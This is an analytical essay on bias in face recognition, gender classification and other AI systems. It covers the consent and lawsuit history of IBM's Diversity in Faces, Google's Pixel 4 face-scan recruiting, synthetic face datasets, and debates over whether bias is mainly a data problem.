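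Skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of about 53 degrees. If the lightness is 40 and the yellowness is the same, the angle is about −34 degrees. A computer can calculate the angle for a million pictures without the dermatologist that Buolamwini and Gebru needed, but poor lighting can make a person's skin look darker and lower the angle.

IBM probably did not use Diversity in Faces in its 2018 fix. It released the improved gender classifier eleven months before that dataset, which had twice as many images as the classifier's supposedly balanced training data. IBM could have used some of the same Flickr photographs earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did.

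### What the people in the photographs had agreed to

In March 2019 NBC News reported that neither the photographers nor the people in the Flickr pictures had expressly agreed to IBM's use of them. ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent* quotes Greg Peverill-Conti, who had taken more than 700 of the pictures, as saying that none of the people he photographed "had any idea". A Creative Commons licence gives the photographer's permission to copy a picture, but not the consent of the person in it, who may not know that the picture is online. Harvey found in *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021) that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the pictures.

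IBM replied that the project was for research rather than commercial use and was meant to make face recognition more accurate, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). The company also said people could opt out. Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets* recounts NBC's finding that it was almost impossible to get a picture removed. Photographers had to email IBM links to their pictures, but IBM had not published a list of the pictures it used. NBC built a search tool so that Flickr users could look for their own pictures, though someone who appeared in a stranger's photograph would still have had little chance of finding it.

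Creative Commons publishes the licences. Its president at the time said that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, allows people to use all kinds of content freely. The organization later added that where copyright does apply, users must follow the licence, including any requirement to credit the photographer. Harvey found that IBM gave no such credit, though doing so would not have helped the people in the photographs.

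### The lawsuits

Illinois has an unusually strict biometric privacy law. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids companies to obtain a scan of a person's "face geometry" without written notice and written consent, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024). Anyone affected can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If 10,000 of IBM's million faces had belonged to Illinois residents, damages for one violation each would have totaled between $10 million and $50 million.

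IBM argued that it was protected because the act doesn't count photographs themselves as biometric identifiers. A judge rejected the argument in September 2020 and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. IBM's legal trouble therefore came from the measurements, which were meant to help researchers check for fairness.

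Steven Vance, an Illinois resident with at least 61 photographs in the collection, sued IBM in January 2020. His complaint, *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020), asked the court to make IBM delete the data, inform everyone who had received it and get the copies back. He and another Flickr user, Tim Janecyk, also sued four companies that they said had obtained the data. The cases ended as follows:

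| Company sued | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Court ruled for the company | October 2022 |
| Amazon | Court ruled for the company | October 2022 |
| IBM | Plaintiffs dropped the case permanently | May 2023 |
| FaceFirst | Plaintiffs dropped the case permanently | October 2023 |
| Google | Settlement on undisclosed terms | October 2025 |

The dates for IBM and FaceFirst, a face recognition company, come from a court filing by Google (2024). Both sides agreed to end those two cases, according to a law firm's overview, Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. No court decided whether IBM broke the law by building the collection.

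Microsoft won mainly because the people who downloaded the data for it were in Washington state and New York, and the Illinois law covers only conduct that takes place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A California judge dismissed the claims against Google for a similar reason in March 2024 but let the plaintiffs file a new complaint. Google got only part of that complaint dismissed in December. On 10 October 2025, MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) reported that Google had settled.

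### What the companies did with IBM's data

In the case against Microsoft, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022) describes two people connected with the company who downloaded the collection in February 2019. One was a contractor comparing face recognition products, including one that Microsoft was thinking of buying. He found that the pictures were poor quality and did not look like passport photographs. The other was an intern studying how race, skin tone and gender affect people's judgements of whether two faces are similar. She needed several pictures of each person, which the collection did not have, and gave up after about half an hour.

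The court found no evidence that Microsoft had benefited from the plaintiffs' data. Amazon had also looked at the collection and decided not to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). The plaintiffs alleged that Google had used the data to improve several products, including Google Photos and its Pixel phones. Google said it was implausible that it had profited from such improvements, and the settlement did not resolve the question.

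There is no documented case of Diversity in Faces narrowing a performance gap in a product. Researchers at IBM or elsewhere may have learned something from it, but the people in the pictures lost some privacy whether or not anyone benefited.

The same case shows how hard it is to recall personal data. IBM's terms allowed only non-commercial research and forbade attempts to identify anyone, but once IBM had sent out the files, it depended on the recipients to follow those terms. Microsoft later found the intern's copy on a research server in New York but could not establish where the contractor had stored his.

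Asking everyone for consent would not have been easy either. Janecyk photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. A company that insisted on written consent would have had to leave those pictures out or take new ones of people it could ask.

### Google's face scans for the Pixel 4

In 2019 Google was developing face unlock for its Pixel 4 phone, a feature that uses face recognition to check that the person holding the phone is its owner. That July, its employees asked people on the street in New York to scan their faces from several angles with what looked like a prototype phone. People signed a waiver and received a $5 gift card, according to ID Tech Wire's *Google Wants Your Photo*.

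That October the New York Daily News published more serious claims about temporary workers whom Google had hired through the staffing company Randstad. Workers said they had been told to look for people with darker skin. 9to5Google wrote that teams in Atlanta had reportedly been sent to find homeless people because they were "least likely to say anything to the media". Some workers said they were told to hide the fact that the phone was recording people and to ask them to "just play with" it.

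Others said they were told to distract people from asking questions and hurry them past the consent form, according to Gizmodo Australia. In California, supervisors reportedly suggested telling people who were short of money that state law let them exchange small gift cards for cash. The Daily News published a photograph of a long line of homeless people in Atlanta waiting to take part.

Google confirmed that the contractors had been working on face unlock and said it had suspended the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019). The claims about deception came from people who had worked on the project, and no court appears to have tested them. Google also does not seem to have published a comparison of face unlock with and without these scans, so outsiders can't tell how much the scans helped darker-skinned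 customers.

If the workers' accounts are right, the company's aim of including more darker-skinned people led it to pressure some of the people least able to refuse. People who sign a form and accept payment haven't given informed consent if they don't know what the phone is recording. Five dollars is very little for a permanent record of someone's face, but higher pay alone would not solve the problem, because a large sum could make it harder for a person without money to say no.

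### Paying people and asking them properly

A company can recruit people openly, explain the purpose, pay them and let them withdraw. Sony did this for FHIBE, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from some 80 countries, released in 2025. Sony made it mainly for testing software for bias.

The main drawback is that FHIBE is small, with about one fiftieth as many pictures as IBM said it used to train its 2018 gender classifier. That is enough to find many performance gaps, but developers would usually need far more training pictures to close them. Letting people withdraw also requires keeping track of who is in which picture, and removing a picture from a collection does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

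Asking fewer people for more pictures each might help. The face recognition models that Gwilliam and colleagues trained usually improved more with extra photographs of the same people than with photographs of new people. Gender classifiers may not benefit in the same way, because they have to learn what many different people look like rather than how to tell them apart.

### Synthetic faces

Another option is to generate pictures of people who do not exist. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained a program to produce new "identities", which are lists of numbers that each describe a face of the race, age and gender the user specifies. An image generator then turns each list into pictures. The researchers could request equal numbers from each group, so their collection was much better balanced than the collections of real photographs they examined.

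They trained a face recognition model on 500,000 of these pictures and compared it with two models trained on other synthetic collections. For each model, they set a threshold at which it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people. They then measured how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person, and divided the highest rate for any racial group by the overall rate. A result of 1 would mean that no group did worse than average.

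| Training collection | Average ratio over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Vec2Face | 1.531 |
| HyperFace | 1.280 |
| SynthFaces | 1.097 |

SynthFaces had the lowest ratio on four of the five benchmarks. The researchers describe the improvement over Vec2Face as 40%, but the averages in their table give 28%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of balanced data, because the SynthFaces model had a larger network and was trained on about 200,000 more pictures than the Vec2Face model.

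The SynthFaces model was less accurate overall, and this makes the ratio harder to interpret. Suppose one model misses 2% of true matches overall and 3% in the worst-served group, for a ratio of 1.5. Another misses 20% overall and 22% in that group, for a ratio of 1.1. The second looks fairer, but it fails people in the worst-served group about seven times as often. (These figures are invented, and the real difference in accuracy may be much smaller.)

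Synthetic faces don't remove the need for real ones either. The program that generates the identities was trained on about 50,000 real faces from three existing collections, including FFHQ, which came from Flickr. For combinations of race and age that were rare in those collections, the program tended to produce faces that were too similar, and the researchers had to filter them out. A shortage of real faces from a group can therefore make its synthetic faces less varied, even when each group has the same number of them.

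The privacy protection is also incomplete. Karpukhin and colleagues checked that the synthetic identities were, on average, far from the nearest real face in the training data. This suggests that most are not close copies of real faces, but a few could be without lowering the average much, and the researchers say they offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

### Who bears the cost of being included

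Leaving a group out of the training data can harm its members. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after face recognition software misidentified him. More training photographs of Black men might make such errors less common. But someone who objects to police use of face recognition has a good reason not to contribute a photograph that would improve it.

Balancing a dataset also means collecting faces from a larger share of the smaller group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population and a company wants half its faces to come from that group. Each member is then nine times as likely as anyone outside the group to be in the collection. With the 19% share that gave the lowest overall error in the earlier allocation example, each member would be only about twice as likely to be in it. The group would give up less privacy, but the performance gap would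 be larger and the product would be less accurate for its members.

How reasonable this exchange is depends on the product. If darker-skinned people let Google scan their faces and its phone then works better for darker-skinned customers, the group benefits, though people who cannot afford the phone get only the gift card. If the product is a gender classifier for advertising, many people may see no benefit in being classified correctly.

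Privacy rules can also make it harder to discover that a product works poorly for a group. The Algorithmic Justice League stopped distributing the parliamentary photographs because of European law. This gave the politicians some control over their pictures, but outside researchers lost a shared test set. Companies can still test their products on private collections.

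## What the two successes are taken to show

The repairs to the gender classifiers and to Perspective became examples in a wider argument about discrimination by software. Some people take them to show that such faults are easy to fix or come mostly from bad data. Others think that nobody should sell gender classifiers, or that accurate face recognition can do more harm than the inaccurate kind. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) calls the two sides "bias-fixers", who believe that better engineering can remove prejudice from these systems, and "bias-blockers", who want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions.

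### Whether the gaps are ordinary defects

Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all narrowed their performance gaps and reduced total error about half a year after learning of the gaps. They concluded that companies can fix such gaps in a reasonable time if they make it a priority, and that doing so serves the commercial aim of an accurate product, as fixing any other defect would.

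How much total error fell depends on who was in the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentary portraits, and the improvement on them accounts for about half of the drop in IBM's total error and nearly four fifths of the drop in Face++'s. On the government benchmark IJB-A, where they made up 4.4% of the people, the same improvement would have lowered total error by only about one percentage point. A company that tests its product on a benchmark like that has little commercial reason to look for the problem, even if fixing it would not reduce accuracy.

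Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, makes a more general case by comparing two of his own studies. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand measured bias in hiring by answering job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. They faxed the applications and waited months for employers to call back. Applicants with white names got 50% more callbacks, but the result didn't show which employers were at fault. Mullainathan also writes that training people out of unconscious bias has a modest effect at best.

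Mullainathan and three colleagues later studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They could in effect query it about hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the results for Black and white patients who were equally sick. After finding a bias, they and the manufacturer each built a prototype of a corrected version. Mullainathan compares the software to a camera calibrated for white skin, which is easier to fix than a photographer who overlooks dark-skinned people.

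This argument assumes that someone independent can test the software and knows what the right answers are. Mullainathan accepts that this takes regulation, which he wrote that the United States lacked. He wanted companies to store the data they use to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded agency to check it. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, told Axios that citizens have no power to examine the systems companies use on them. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the gender classifiers only because the companies sold them to any developer.

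The companies also seem to have fixed mainly what the auditors had measured, since Microsoft and Amazon still had large gaps in age estimation. The second audit supports the claim that a company can quickly fix a gap once someone has pointed it out, but it provides much less evidence about gaps that nobody has looked for.

### Whether bias is mainly a data problem

In June 2020 people began trying out PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce for one that would look the same when pixelated, but it can't recover the original face. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man.

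The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reproduces the argument that followed on Twitter. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist at the time, wrote that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed the generator's training pictures, which mostly showed white people, and predicted that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

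LeCun answered that he had not meant to blame data alone, and listed other causes of bias, including the design of the model, the objective it is trained to meet and the way people use it. His narrower claim was that data is the primary source of bias in modern networks, because they learn from raw pixels what features of a picture to look at. Engineers used to choose those features by hand, he said, and could build in bias that way. He recommended showing the network each category of example equally often during training.

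Gebru was also making a point about society. In a tutorial that same month, quoted by VentureBeat, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and asked computer vision researchers to consider how people use their technology to marginalize others. LeCun's explanation of why PULSE produced a white man could be correct without addressing this point.

Evidence supports two explanations of the Obama picture. PULSE's creators blamed unbalanced data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after they retrained the system on more diverse pictures, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same generator and pixelated picture by starting the search in different random places. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he blamed PULSE's way of choosing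 a face rather than the data. The generator had evidently learned to draw such faces, but PULSE's search had not found them.

A design choice can change a program's output even when the data stays the same. Suppose, for example, that ten faces fit a pixelated picture equally well, seven with a skin brightness of 80 and three with a brightness of 30. A program that minimizes the average squared error will return the mean, 65. One that minimizes the average absolute error will return the median, 80, so it never produces dark skin. One that picks a fitting face at random will produce dark skin three times in ten. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of the researchers who replied to LeCun, also pointed to the choice between squared and absolute error, though he expected absolute error to produce more Black faces.

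In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker makes the general argument that a model can amplify the biases in its data, and that some designs do this more than others. She writes that correcting the data is costly and requires the developer to know in advance which characteristics matter and to have labels for them. Changing the design may be less of a burden. *Bias in the Machine?* repeats her two conditions and adds that developers rarely meet them in practice.

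An experiment on gender classification supports her. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) tests a training method that makes it hard to tell from a finished model whether a particular person's picture was in the training data. The method limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. The researchers used 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people from IBM's Diversity in Faces and 500 pictures of darker-skinned people from another collection. Compared with ordinary training on the same pictures, this method lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned people, probably because a network learns about rare kinds of face from a few examples that each change it a lot, and the method limits those changes.

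Data still played a part in this result, since lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 59 to 1. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on a rare one. But on two census datasets, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority.

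LeCun's practical advice is better supported than his slogan. Rolf and colleagues compared changing the make-up of the training data with giving more weight to examples from small groups, which is a change to the training method. Weighting helped when a group was badly under-represented, but the make-up of the data influenced accuracy most consistently. Jigsaw's experiment also isolated an effect of data. Changes to other parts of a system can still be worthwhile. For sentences containing "gay", a different threshold would also have removed most of Perspective's errors.

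### Gender labels and the people they leave out

A classifier that can answer only "male" or "female" will be wrong about every non-binary person, however many photographs it learns from. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017. About 95% treated gender as having two categories, 72% as unchangeable, and 60% as visible in a person's body.

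Keyes argues that software built on these assumptions puts transgender people at risk, because their gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth. Some papers suggested using gender recognition to guard bathrooms, alerting a human operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in. If the software labelled a trans woman "male", she could have to deal with a security guard or the police.

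*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) measured the errors by running 2,450 public Instagram photographs through four companies' products. The photographs came from seven hashtags that people use to describe their gender, with 350 for each. The table shows how often each product's label matched the hashtag.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
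| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers did not need to measure the zeros, because none of the products could return a correct label for these people.

The products did have a correct label for trans men and trans women, so more data might help with them. Scheuerman and colleagues think the companies' training data probably contained few trans people whose appearance differed from what is usual for their gender. But they write that "a diversity of training data will not address this bias". This is right for non-binary people but probably too strong for trans men. Microsoft's product was 27 points less accurate on #transman than on #man, far more than chance would explain with 350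 pictures per hashtag. Training on more pictures of trans men would probably narrow that gap. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because some people who posted under #man may be trans, and those who use #transman may not be typical of trans men.

Keyes discusses this remedy and accepts that developers have built classifiers using pictures of trans people, but objects that such a classifier still assigns a gender from outside. Being trans, Keyes argues, means that a person's own knowledge of their gender counts for more than what other people assume. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that labels people without their consent "a contradiction in terms" and advises developers not to build gender recognition at all.

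How far this argument applies depends on what the customer wants to know. If they want to know how people identify, a photograph often doesn't contain the answer, and the resulting error is noise that more photographs can't remove. A classifier can correctly predict how a stranger would perceive someone, provided that nobody mistakes the answer for the person's gender. Keyes replies that customers usually want to know something else. An advertiser wants to know what a person might buy, and can look at the person's interests directly. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that a company selling make-up would do better with software that detects make-up. Google's image service already did without gender classification.

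A developer could add "non-binary" as a third label, but non-binary people don't share a common appearance that software could learn. Scheuerman and colleagues also warn of the risks of training software to pick out trans people, and mention governments hostile to them as possible users.

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, propose letting people correct the label. Their program shows a user its guess and waits five seconds for the user to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary" instead. The user's answer is final, and silence counts as agreement. The program learns from pictures labelled only male or female, so its first guess is always wrong for non-binary people. Users can choose to add their pictures and corrections to the training data, which the researchers expect will improve the program's guesses. That seems optimistic, for the same reason that a third label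 is difficult.

The proposal works only if the person can answer, so an online clothes shop could use it but a sign that guesses the gender of passers-by could not. Quaresmini and Zanotti also say that nobody should use gender recognition to decide who gets a service or an advantage, because its mistakes would shut trans people out. They describe Giggle, an Australian app for women. Its software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a human reviewer later looked at her picture and blocked her.

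In the remaining cases, it isn't clear what the photograph adds, because a shop willing to accept whatever its customers say could ask them instead.

### Whether accuracy is the main harm

Some critics object to the goal of better accuracy. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the software developer Nabil Hassein, who is Black, opposed efforts to make face recognition work better on Black faces. He expected the police to use it against Black people, so he saw no benefit in having it recognize them more reliably. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that treating bias as a technical problem distracts people from asking whether a system should exist, and that fixing the bias can help the system spread.

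In their report on the second audit, Raji and Buolamwini draw a related distinction between algorithmic fairness and algorithmic justice. They argue that companies can move towards fairness by reducing error rates for particular groups, but that justice also requires changes in how companies develop and sell face analysis and how governments regulate it, because people can still abuse an accurate product. According to Prospect, Buolamwini and the Algorithmic Justice League now work on many problems well beyond sparse or biased data. Axios reported a question that the computer scientist Abeba Birhane put to developers: "This tool that I'm developing, is it even necessary in the first place?"

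The claim that work on bias distracts people is partly empirical. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, supports it by citing reports which argue that a focus on removing bias from data and algorithms is likely to draw attention away from more serious harms. The history of the face audits is mostly evidence against the claim. VentureBeat counts *Gender Shades* among the reasons that members of Congress wanted to ban federal use of face recognition, and writes that it played a major role in the decisions of Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to stop or limit sales to the police. The audit gave opponents of the technology a simple finding to cite. The discussion continued, though companies may have hoped that fixing the gap would end it.

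The main reply to Hassein is that people often can't choose whether a system is used on them. If the police are going to use face recognition anyway, a Black man is safer if it doesn't confuse him with someone else. This is a good argument as long as better accuracy doesn't change how much the police use the software. Suppose they run 1,000 searches a year and 2% of them, or 20, point to an innocent person. If new software lowers the rate to 0.5% and the police respond by running 10,000 searches, that number rises to 50. These figures are invented, and how police forces would respond is an empirical question.

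Reducing errors also doesn't help people whom the software identifies correctly. If the police photograph a peaceful demonstration and use face recognition to find out who was there, each correct match harms the person identified. Better accuracy on darker-skinned people would then make things worse for them.

Perspective is a much weaker example for this argument. Gay commenters benefit when the filter stops flagging their harmless comments, and the improvement did not require collecting photos of anyone's face or make commenters easier to track. Someone who opposes all automatic moderation could still object, but if a website is going to filter comments anyway, it is hard to see how gay users would be better off with the 2017 version.

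### When more data is likely to help elsewhere

Both systems had advantages that others may lack. Most people looking at an official portrait or reading "I am a gay man" would agree on what the classifier's output should have been. Outsiders had also identified exactly which groups the errors affected, and the companies could obtain suitable examples, though sometimes to the detriment of the people in the pictures.

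Perspective's record suggests that these conditions matter. Its scores improved for comments about gay people, where all the conditions held, but not for short comments about Black people, about whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. For comments in African American English, the raters' labels were in doubt.

Hiring software often fails the first test, because employers can't easily check who would have been the best person for a job. In response to Mullainathan, Fortune (2019) argued that removing bias from such software is harder in practice than he suggests, partly because the real goal is unclear. It describes a study of 19 companies that sell this software. Manish Raghavan, who led the study, said the companies point to rising diversity among their customers' hires, but that recommending more people "is not a guarantee you are recommending the right people".

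Ghassemi and Nsoesie write in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (2022) that machine learning has traditionally treated its labels as objective truths, while health data reflects a long history of discrimination. For example, a diagnosis appears in the records only if the patient was able to see a doctor and the doctor recognized the illness.

### A health score that more data would not have fixed

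In the health software that Mullainathan and his colleagues studied, the problem was the label itself. Software of this kind had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Health systems wanted to find their sickest patients, but the software's designers measured sickness by spending on a patient's care, because that data was easy to get. American society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Mullainathan writes that removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who get extra help.

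Suppose two patients are equally sick, and a hospital spends $10,000 a year on the white patient and $7,000 on the Black patient. If a program predicts both amounts perfectly, an audit would find no performance gap. But if the hospital gives extra help to everyone whose predicted spending is above $8,000, only the white patient gets it. Training the program on more Black patients' records would not change this, because those records would further support the $7,000 prediction.

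Finding the fault required comparing the program's scores with a measure of sickness other than spending. The fix was to change what the program predicts. The case therefore supports Mullainathan's view that software is easier to correct than people, but it is a counterexample to the idea that developers can remove bias by collecting more examples of the same kind.

A score trained on past arrests is harder to repair than the health software, whose designers could replace spending with a better measure of sickness. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and the program will rate them as more dangerous. Developers can't replace arrests in the same way, because nobody has a list of everyone who committed a crime, including those the police never caught. Surveys of victims can show roughly how much crime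 there is, but not which people in the training data should have a different label.
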